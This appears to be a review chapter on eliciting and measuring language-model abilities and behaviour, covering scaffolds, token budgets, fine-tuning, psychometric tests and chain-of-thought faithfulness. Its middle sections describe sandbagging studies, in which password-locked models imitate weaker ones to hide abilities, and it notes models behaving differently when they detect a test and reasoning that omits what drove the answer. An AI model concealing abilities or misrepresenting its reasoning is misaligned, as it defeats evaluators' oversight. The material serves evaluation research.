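Best-of-n selection also samples n replies, but a scoring program chooses the best one, so the result depends heavily on the scorer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 83% when p = 0.2 and n = 8. A perfect scorer would reach this figure, while choosing at random would leave accuracy at 20%. Perfect selection is realistic when a program can check the answer, for instance by running tests on code, but not for most open questions.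 *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model, therefore warns against comparing best-of-n scores with single-attempt scores.

### Adding tools and a scaffold

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured how much models' performance could improve with better scaffolds and further training. METR's agents attempted 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service, with up to 500,000 tokens per task.

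With a basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded on 30%. METR then added more tools and used a second model, which it had trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the 8-point increase was not statistically significant.

Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, performed noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. A scaffold can therefore make a model look less capable as well as more capable, so an evaluator should compare any new scaffold with a simple one.

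These figures are a rough guide to the gap for 2023 models. METR included some task types only after a related agent had solved at least one of the tasks, which may exaggerate the differences. It also spent only a day or two improving the prompt for the raw model. But it left several obvious techniques untried, so the remaining gap could be larger than 8 points.

### Giving the model a larger budget

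*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that small token budgets now hide a great deal of what models can do. The researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. They allowed 5 million tokens for each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, whereas published evaluations typically allow about 64,000.

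The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the software summarised earlier work when the text grew too long. In one condition, the software reported to the model whether each submission was correct, and in the other it reported only that it had saved the answer.

Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on Humanity's Last Exam, TerminalBench (which tests command-line work) and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (though with only 12 problems). Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore understate what newer models can do more than it does for older ones, and hide some of the progress between them.

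The best way to use the tokens also depended on the task. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, while feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting the token budget among separate attempts worked best on question-answering tests without tools.

More tokens don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with the budget, though unevenly, but that a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, which tests defensive security work. Agents often kept searching after they had missed the crucial piece of evidence.

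An evaluator can estimate the effect of smaller token budgets from one long run. If an agent solves a task after 800,000 tokens, the run counts as a success at a budget of 1 million and a failure at 500,000. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends this method because it compares budgets using the same model and the same attempt. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. This assumption was reasonable for METR's agents, which did not know their budgets, but an agent that knows its limit might choose a quicker approach.

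### What stronger methods do to a comparison

Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task, requires the most access to the model and can change it the most. The table compares fine-tuning with the other methods.

| Method | Main cost | What a second team needs | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | A longer prompt for every question | The examples and their order | The same examples may suit one model better |
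| Majority voting | n replies per question | n, the sampling settings and a rule for ties | Fair if n is the same, and less noisy than single replies |
| Best-of-n | n replies and a scorer | The scorer as well as the prompts | The scorer may favour one model's style |
| Tools and scaffold | Engineering time and longer runs | The code, tool versions and test environment | A shared scaffold may suit one model, while separate ones also compare the engineers' efforts |
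| Larger budget | Up to millions of tokens per task | The token limit and the rules on submissions and feedback | Needs matched budgets, preferably over a wide range |
| Fine-tuning | Demonstrations, computation and training access | The training data, settings and random seeds | Compares newly trained models, not the originals |

Stronger elicitation makes a test harder to repeat because there is more to record and more that can change. The budget is the easiest item to leave out. *CT0* notes that a Cybench score reported without the budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

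### Sorting failures and adding a margin

An evaluator could keep improving a scaffold indefinitely. Guidelines from METR (2024) offer a way to decide when to stop. They aim to estimate what a model could do after moderate further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to carry out all of it:

1. **Start with basic elicitation.** Train the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it the best available scaffold, and use the strongest version.
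2. **Run development tasks and read the failures.** Keep these tasks separate from the final test.
3. **Sort the failures.** A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on almost any task, as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A trade-off has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, careful checking prevents mistakes but can use up the token budget.
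4. **Improve the agent and repeat.** Stop after fixing all spurious failures and addressing every major type of failure. Alternatively, stop after addressing the five main causes if new types keep appearing.
5. **Run the test tasks.** Correct any remaining spurious failures, either by fixing and rerunning them or by counting them as successes. Leave real failures as they are.
6. **Check for warning signs.** A much higher score on the development tasks suggests overfitting, meaning that the agent has become too specialised in them. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation.
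7. **Report the failures and add a safety margin.** The evaluators should explain every imperfect test run and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically.

A safety margin allows for progress that others may make later. Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions if a model could succeed on 50% of a set of tasks. The model scores 38%, with a 95% interval from 32% to 44%, and the evaluators expect later elicitation to add 8 points. Adding those points gives a central estimate of 46%, which is below the threshold, and an upper end of 52%, which is above it. A cautious evaluator would therefore treat the model as having reached the threshold, or run more tasks to narrow the interval.

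The accompanying example protocol from METR (2024) suggests a computing budget worth at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. Its test for adequate elicitation is whether another team could quickly and predictably do better on the test tasks.

Sorting failures takes judgement. METR's *Resources* acknowledges that evaluators may overestimate a model if they excuse real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss failures that are easy to fix. Counting a failed run as a success is the most contestable step, so a report should give the score with and without such corrections. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses and had not yet used them for a full evaluation. It hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the work within a month.

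In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI treats elicitation more like an ordinary experiment. It asks researchers to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study, which can expose a broken tool before the team spends its budget on the full test. AISI also warns against data leakage, where test answers get into the material used to improve the agent. Researchers should also check for differences between the training and test tasks, because a technique that works on one set may not work on the other.

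AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. These records also show outsiders how many techniques a team tried before it found one that worked. The protocol helps to show whether a technique worked, so it complements METR's guidelines, which sort failures to help show what still limits the model.

### Testing elicitation on models with a hidden ability

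To find out whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password measures the model's ability, which another team can then try to recover without the password.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered most of the hidden ability in mathematics and programming, often from a single demonstration. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because an answer letter gives the model less to learn from than a full solution. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many the team used.

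For cases without demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from its successes. This often worked, but it failed when the model's visible performance was so poor that it almost never produced a correct solution. This seriously limits evaluators who want to test abilities that human experts can't demonstrate.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test harder by adding ordinary models. (Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test.) One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to identify those two. One of them, Cedar, imitated a smaller model unless it received its password. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar counted the trombones as one and answered 8, which looks like a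 mistake a weak model would make. With the password, it correctly answered 11.

The second team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, and looked for unusually large improvements. But some ordinary models improved more than Cedar did, even with irrelevant prompts, and the team classified only one of the five models correctly. When the team could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single demonstration of the right task recovered the hidden performance of both models, though the team ran out of time to try this on the second one during the game.

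These experiments support using fine-tuning to recover an ability more than they support using it to prove that a model was hiding one. They may also make recovery look too easy, because a password is a simple switch and a model could hide an ability for other reasons that are harder to train away.

### Is fine-tuning always stronger than prompting?

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models to underperform and then tried to recover their ability. The table gives the models' accuracy on MMLU. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small number of added parameters.

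| Model | No elicitation (%) | Five examples (%) | Evaluator begins the answer (%) | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 30.8 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 67.8 | 57.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 42.3 | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 | 74.5 | – |

Fine-tuning recovered far more than prompting on Mistral and Llama, but prompting with five examples worked best on Qwen. Fine-tuning was also less predictable. Full fine-tuning of Qwen averaged 63.6% ± 19.3 points over five runs, so a team that trained the model only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

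On two password-locked Mistral models, prompting reached 50% to 58%, while standard fine-tuning reached only 18% to 39%. Too little training data may explain why this seems to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues. The benchmarks were all multiple choice, a format for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred demonstrations. An evaluator who has to rule out an ability should try both prompting and fine-tuning, with more than one training run, before trusting a low score.

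### When elicitation goes too far

Strong elicitation can also make a model seem more capable than it is. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the password raised the second hiding model's score on a hacking test by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35, so the training had done more than remove the suppression. The training also raised one ordinary model's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond by 10 points.

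In the clearest example, tic-tac-toe, training on one successful game brought most models close to a perfect score. The computer opponent always replied the same way, so a model could repeat the winning moves. Testing the models against a different opponent would have shown how much of the game they had learned.

Choosing a model or prompt by its score on the test questions also biases the result. Taylor and colleagues' second team saved the model at several points during training and kept the version that improved most on the evaluation. This suited a search for hidden ability, but it inflates the score, as does reporting the best of 16 prompts.

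A test can also give the model help that no realistic user would have. Someone trying to break into a computer learns at once whether an attempt worked, so telling the model when it has succeeded may be realistic in a hacking test, but a patient with a medical question gets no such feedback. McFadyen and colleagues' two conditions are useful because if a model does well only when the software confirms correct answers, its score may reflect guessing and checking more than the ability to recognise a good answer.

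### How much effort does the purpose require?

When comparing models, testing them under equal conditions matters more than getting the best performance from each. One fixed prompt may be enough for a quick first comparison, if researchers report that the scores could change with better elicitation. For models that use tools or reason at length, McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting scores over a wide range of matched budgets. A single ranking would be misleading if one model leads at 100,000 tokens and another at 10 million.

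Testers need to put in more effort when they assess risk, because missing a dangerous ability is the more serious mistake. How much effort they need depends on who might misuse the model. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Low-budget tests show what an ordinary user could do, but estimating what a well-funded group could do takes a high-budget test. A developer that plans to release a model's weights also has to consider that strangers could fine-tune it.

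Strong elicitation helps forecast what later models may do with less help. Eli and Joel's *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* expresses the benefit of such techniques as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a model trained with five times as much compute scores 50% without the scaffold, the gain is fivefold. AISI cites research that found gains of between five and twenty times. This unit lets researchers compare different techniques, but a gain measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another.

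Published studies often give too little detail to serve any of these purposes. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. About half of the audited abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general, so a reader could take a weakly prompted model's failure as a limit of the technology.

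A test with no single serious fault can still understate a model considerably, because small shortfalls compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine aspects of a test, such as the model, the tools and the prompt. If each retains 95% of the best possible performance and the effects multiply, 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. This calculation is a simplification because the effects are not independent, and a larger budget, for example, can partly make up for a poor scaffold.

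### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators can use only the methods that the developer's access permits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three degrees of access to a model:

| Access | What the evaluator gets | Elicitation it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's replies, sometimes with its chain of thought | Prompting, voting, best-of-n, scaffolds and larger budgets |
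| Grey-box | Also some internal data, such as token probabilities | The same methods, with less noisy measurements |
| White-box | Full access to the model, including training | Also unrestricted fine-tuning |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box for significant jumps in ability, and white-box for the largest jumps or when the decision to release a model depends on the result. Wider access carries some risk of leaks, which developers can reduce with legal agreements and controlled interfaces.

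Time can limit an evaluation as much as access does. Two outside evaluators, AISI and Apollo Research, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR's guidelines call for repeated rounds of reading and fixing failures, and few rounds fit into a week. Evaluators with so little time should prepare the scaffold and development tasks beforehand and look for spurious failures first, since those are the quickest to fix.

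Black-box evaluators can still ask for changes that require little work from the developer. A version of the model without refusals or safety filters and access to the chain of thought both help to distinguish refusal from inability. Higher rate limits allow enough runs for a statistically useful result. Without these changes, tests of the public version may mostly measure its safeguards.

Black-box testing can show that a model solved 38% of the tasks with a given set of tools and 500,000 tokens, but it cannot show that the model is incapable of the other 62%, particularly if the evaluator had no chance to fine-tune it. METR could fine-tune its GPT-4 agents only through OpenAI's public interface, and it thought that full access to the weights might have produced substantially stronger results.

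## Using prompts to study how models behave

Most studies of behaviour have no answer key, unlike tests of ability. If a model disagrees with the statement "I worry about things", nobody can mark the reply right or wrong. Researchers collect many such replies and use them to infer a trait, such as a value, a bias or a personality.

A team can report how often a model picks the safer of two lotteries without any theory about the model. To call the model risk-averse, the team also has to show that the difference in risk caused those choices, rather than, for example, a habit of picking option A.

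Researchers call this approach machine psychology. Vaugrante and colleagues describe it as treating the model as a black box and looking for patterns between inputs and outputs, much as psychologists study minds through behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes adapting experiments made for people from designing new tests for models. An adapted experiment comes with human results for comparison, but it assumes a participant with a body, beliefs and a lasting sense of self, none of which language models have in any obvious sense.

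Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas which reported that GPT models, like people, preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. Many of these preferences reversed when a second team changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

### When the model knows the test

Many psychological tests have circulated on the web for years, so a model may have learned the questions along with typical answers. A model that reproduces typical answers to a well-known personality questionnaire will look consistent, but the consistency comes from its training data. Lin notes that such coherence can disappear when the wording departs from the familiar version. (Models can also notice that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.)

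A small change to a story can show that a model is recalling an answer instead of working it out. In a false-belief task, the model has to infer what a character believes when the character lacks information that the reader has. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a case in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it. An object on a box is in plain view, so GPT-4 was presumably still giving the answer to the familiar story.

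A model that habitually gives the same answer can also appear to understand. In a faux pas test, someone in a story makes a hurtful remark, and test-takers must say whether the speaker knew it would hurt. LLaMA-2-70B beat both people and GPT-4 on this test because it nearly always answered that the speaker didn't know, which was correct. When researchers added stories in which the speaker clearly did know, its answers barely changed. GPT-4 failed because it would not commit to an answer when asked "Did they know?", but it answered correctly when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know.

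Researchers can remedy both problems by writing new items that serve the same purpose as the old ones, including some for which the habitual answer is wrong.

### Does a sentence about agreement create social pressure?

A prompt can produce the expected behaviour without triggering the intended process. To study social pressure, a researcher might write "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" and find that the model agrees with X more often. Lin points out that conformity in people involves protecting one's status, wanting to belong and fearing exclusion. The model may only be continuing the text, which would produce the same replies as social pressure because reports of agreement tend to precede more agreement in its training data.

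The sentence is also evidence about the right answer. If everyone agrees that a bridge is unsafe, it is sensible to agree with them, regardless of any wish to fit in. A better experiment would keep the majority the same and vary whether other people will see the reply, since status and belonging matter less in private. But a model could have learned from text that people speak more freely in private, so even a positive result would support a claim about what the model does but not about why it does it.

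Models often treat an experimental change as evidence about the rest of the situation. In a study Lin describes, researchers raised the price of a product from $5 to $8. The model inferred that other prices had changed too, and its simulated demand at first rose with the price. Telling the model about the experiment produced a plausible demand curve, though it could also change the behaviour under study.

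### Are opinions stable under rewording?

In early studies, researchers gave models political and social surveys and compared the answers with those of human groups. By 2024, several teams had found that the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options and on whether the model had to choose one. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues asked in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (July 2026) whether this sensitivity is specific to opinion questions or affects factual questions equally.

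The study tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) at temperature zero. The factual questions came from MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench-Easy, which tests knowledge of cultures. The belief-style questions came from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. For each question, consistency is the share of prompt versions that produce the most common answer. If a model answers "agree" under six of eight versions, its consistency is 0.75.

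| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief-style questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
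| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.062 |

Belief-style answers were less stable under every kind of change, but only slightly so when just the wording changed. Layout and how the options were presented mattered much more.

The figures for option order are suspiciously low. Consistency can't be lower than accuracy, because the correct answer is one of the answers counted. A consistency of 0.485 on factual questions would therefore mean that the models got fewer than half of them right, which is poor for ARC and MMLU. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the paper's methods section describes converting changed labels back to the originals but doesn't mention doing so for shuffled options. If the scoring compared letters, a model that kept choosing the same answer would have looked inconsistent because the answer's letter changed. Without option order, the averages are 0.910 and 0.863,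 which leaves a smaller gap.

The number of options could also explain part of the gap, since random answers agree less often when there are more options. Kamal and colleagues name only the model families, not the versions or sizes, so nobody can rerun the test exactly.

Every prompt in the study required the model to choose one option. This makes scoring easy, but it can produce an opinion the model would not otherwise give. Suppose a model would respond to an open-ended question about a wealth tax by setting out both sides and declining to choose. If it had to pick between "agree" and "disagree", a slight preference for one label would be recorded as a political position. An evaluator can check for this by asking some of the questions in open-ended form and counting how often the model takes a side.

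### Do personality scores measure personality?

Personality questionnaires usually mix statements that count towards a trait with statements that count against it. For neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it, so a person who agrees with everything gets a middling score instead of a high one. Models sometimes agree with everything, including both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

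Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use the two kinds of statement to separate a trait from a habit of answering. Let m be the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait and b the response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. An answer is then

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise,

where k is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for reversed ones. If F is the average answer to ordinary statements and R the average answer to reversed ones, then

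θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a person averages 4 on "I worry" statements and 2 on "I keep my cool" statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. This gives a trait score of θ = 4 and an agreement bias of b = 0, so the person is a worrier. A model that averages 4 on both has θ = 3 and b = 1, which indicates a neutral trait and a tendency to agree. A questionnaire without the reversed "I keep my cool" statements would give both a score of 4.

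Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. F and R were negatively correlated among people (−0.69 to −0.82 for the five traits) but positively correlated among models (0.61 to 0.81). Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

These percentages describe differences between models. If developers train all their assistants to be equally agreeable, the trait could be real and still account for little of the difference. But the models also clustered near the midpoint of the trait scale, which one would not expect if they shared strong traits.

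The bias also makes questionnaires look reliable. Psychologists often measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the answers to a scale's items rise and fall together, and they usually accept values above 0.70. Across 29 personality and risk measures, alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96 when almost no items were reversed, but fell to around zero or below when half were. The same happened with behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries, so replacing a questionnaire with a task doesn't solve the problem.

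More capable models were less biased, but the bias was still too large. Its average size was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for the ten commercial models and 0.09 for the average person. Even leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles depending on which kind of statement Meyer and colleagues used.

### The case for psychometrics

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave 248 people a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations, and gave the same questionnaire 500 times each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. The items measure perceived usefulness, ease of use and intention to buy. According to the theory behind the questionnaire, usefulness and ease of use predict intention.

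The models did well by the usual criteria. Alpha was between 0.79 and 0.96 for every model except LLaMA-2, which failed on two of the three scales. Both predictors were positively related to intention in all four models, as they were in people. The newer model in each family scored higher than its predecessor on most of these criteria.

The way Li and colleagues collected the answers weakens the evidence from alpha. Repeated runs gave nearly identical replies, so the team started each run with a random answer to a random question. The model then answered the remaining questions one by one, with all the earlier answers in its prompt. A run that began with a 2 could continue with low numbers, and one that began with a 6 could continue with high ones. The items would then correlate strongly across 500 runs even if the model had no view of Amazon. Lin warns that consistency within a conversation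 can come from the earlier text and is not evidence of a trait. All 13 items are also positively worded, which makes response bias look like reliability.

However, copying earlier numbers can't fully explain the correlations. Copying alone would make all 13 items correlate about equally, but items about usefulness correlated more strongly with each other than with items about ease of use. The models therefore distinguished the topics. This supports Li and colleagues' narrower claim that models can predict how one person's answers relate to each other, but it doesn't show that a model has attitudes of its own.

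The table shows how strongly each factor predicted intention to buy.

| Respondents | Weight of usefulness | Weight of ease of use | Variation in intention explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 | 44.3 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 19.7 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 37.3 |
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 | 59.9 |

Li and colleagues count this as agreement with the human data because all the weights are positive and statistically significant. But ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness to people, and less than usefulness in every model. A shop that relied on the models might improve the wrong thing. (People's ratings of the two factors were closely correlated, at 0.75, so the human weights are themselves uncertain.)

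The models were also old for a paper published in 2026. Newer models might score higher, since scores improved within each family, but two pairs of models are little evidence of a trend. A higher score can also be a worse match to people. Alpha for intention to buy was 0.83 for people, 0.85 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4o. Repeating the study on current models, with reversed items and a separate conversation for each question, would be a much stronger test.

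Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, make a better case that models have measurable traits, though not human ones. They found two patterns in models' answers to questionnaires designed for humans. One is how far a model claims distress, loss of control and other experiences that developers may consider unsafe. The other is how far it describes itself as warm, absorbed and concerned with meaning.

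Each item was asked in a separate conversation, so the model could not copy its earlier answers. Scores for the same trait correlated at 0.84 across three versions of the questionnaire that shared no sentences, and at 0.93 over eight months. Only 4 of the 24 items for each trait were reversed, so response bias could have inflated the results. But a general tendency to agree would raise scores on both traits together, and the two correlated at only 0.27.

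Plisiecki and colleagues then traced the traits to training. Of the 67 open-weight models they could test before and after post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), 62 described themselves more warmly afterwards. Some models also avoided making claims about themselves that they readily made when answering as someone else. The quarter of models that claimed the least distress endorsed distress items at 0.19 on a 0-to-1 scale when answering as themselves, but at 0.47 as a simulated person.

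A stable self-description may still be a poor guide to behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with ratings of their behaviour, using traits designed for models. Human raters and AI judges agreed moderately about the behaviour (average correlation 0.51), but the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Verbosity was the only trait on which the measures agreed. An evaluator who wants to know how a model treats its users should therefore observe it with users instead of giving it a questionnaire.

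### From a prompt to a defensible claim

Lin's framework, first circulated in 2025, combines psychometrics, which tests construct validity, with causal inference, which relies on experimental control. Research on model behaviour usually needs both, because the same reply serves as a measurement and an experimental outcome.

Stronger claims require more evidence. A team that uses a model to sort texts by topic needs accurate and repeatable labels. If the team describes the model itself as anxious or conformist, it also needs evidence that the scores reflect such a trait. If it uses the model in place of people, the model's responses must also match human data. The most demanding claim, that a model works like a human mind, requires evidence about the model's internal processes.

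Lin's workflow turns this into six stages. Here they are applied to an invented study of whether a model gives in to majority opinion:

1. **Define the claim.** The team wants to describe one model's behaviour, not to simulate people or explain human conformity.
2. **Build and check the measure.** The team writes 60 new statements on matters of opinion, such as "City centres should ban cars", to be rated from 1 to 5. It tests two wordings of each and repeats the whole set in fresh conversations until the average score is precise to within 0.2 points. It calls the measure "shift towards a reported majority", because "conformity" would assume the conclusion. (In Lin's own example, "LLM selfhood" becomes "self-referential response consistency".)
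3. **Design the experiment.** Each statement appears once after "Everyone agrees with this" and once after "Everyone disagrees with this". The shift is half the difference between the two ratings, so a habit of giving high ratings cancels out. The team varies the order of the options in both conditions and registers the plan.
4. **Run and record it.** The team saves the model version, dates, settings, exact prompts and raw replies, and notes any departure from the plan.
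5. **Analyse it by statement.** Suppose the average ratings are 3.9 and 2.9, a shift of 0.5 points. If the shifts for the 60 statements have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. Twenty replies to each statement would not make 1,200 independent observations.
6. **Limit the conclusion.** The team can report that this model's ratings moved about half a point towards a reported majority under these prompts. It can't report that the model felt pressure or wanted to belong.

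If the measure fails in the second stage, for instance because the two wordings give unrelated scores, the team should redesign it before running the experiment. The team has to check even a good measure again when the model changes.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers use models in place of people by describing a person in the prompt and asking for that person's answer. The method is fast and cheap, but the evidence for it is mixed. Lin reports that Aher and colleagues (2023) used it to reproduce human behaviour in two classic experiments. In the first, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. In the second, Milgram's study of obedience, participants obeyed orders to give someone what they believed were electric shocks.

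Both experiments are famous, so the models may have learned the results from their training data. The Milgram result also depends on the prompt. In a later study, simulated participants described as highly agreeable stopped obeying much earlier than those given no personality description.

When Aher and colleagues used language models to simulate people, they failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of the average of many guesses to be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. Averaging helps because people make different mistakes. If four people guess that a jar of 100 sweets contains 60, 90, 110 and 140, their average is exactly right. Four simulated people who share one model's knowledge might all guess 90, in which case averaging would not help.

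The same lack of variety explains why matching an average is weak evidence. Suppose half of a population rates a policy 1 and the other half rates it 5. A model that always answers 3 matches the average, although nobody holds that view. When Bisbee and colleagues (2024) simulated political attitudes with ChatGPT, the averages were close to those of real Americans, but the answers varied too little and some relationships between variables were reversed.

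*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a simulation has to match beyond the average. Four of the seven authors are affiliated with Artificial Societies, a company involved in the research programme, but the paper's standards are stricter than common practice. Its example is an electricity tariff meant to shift electric car charging to hours with plenty of renewable power. The table extends this example to all of the paper's comparisons.

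| What to compare with people | In the charging study |
|---|---|
| Average | The share of households that charge during the target hours |
| Spread | How much charging times vary, which limits how far the tariff can shift them |
| Response process | Whether question order changes the answers as it does for people |
| Structure | The link between type of household and charging time |
| Effect of a change | How far the tariff moves charging |
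| Real behaviour | Charging times from electricity meters, not stated intentions |

A simulation can also fail by being more consistent than people are. When people rate their life as a whole and one part of it, the two ratings correlate at about 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question comes first. A simulated population that gave the same correlation in both orders would be useless for testing the effect of question order.

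Kutzner and colleagues want all these comparisons made separately for each relevant group, because errors can cancel out in the total. A simulation could predict the overall shift in charging correctly while overstating it for tenants without their own charger.

Models may find it easier to predict the effect of an experiment than to reproduce a population. Kutzner and colleagues cite a large comparison in which models' predictions correlated strongly with the effects measured in people but consistently overestimated their size. Such predictions can help researchers choose which interventions to test. A small human sample can also correct simulated estimates, which in one study reduced errors from between 24% and 86% to below 5%.

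Better training may restore some of the missing variety. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on people's writing, questionnaires, everyday choices and behaviour in experiments. Researchers should make the same comparisons with Chiron, particularly of spread.

### Can written reasoning show why a model acted?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer that follows it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can look like an explanation of the answer without being faithful. When they added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer, the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

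Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test of this kind on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included the user's own opinion and information the model should not have had. Young selected the runs in which a hint had changed the answer and measured how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

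The rates depend on how the replies are scored. Three methods of scoring the same 10,276 replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and when the hint was the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more than chance would predict. But even the best model didn't mention the hint in about one case in ten, so reasoning that doesn't mention a cue is poor evidence that the cue had no effect.

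Another kind of test changes the model's reasoning instead of the question. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes three early versions by Lanham and colleagues: asking for the answer before the reasoning is complete, inserting a mistake into it, and rephrasing it. If a mistake in one step changes the answer, the model seems to have relied on that step.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found a confound in the tests that insert mistakes. Solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so a mistake inserted near the end can change the stated answer as well as the reasoning, and the model may simply copy that answer. With this line in place, corrupting the last third of each solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points.

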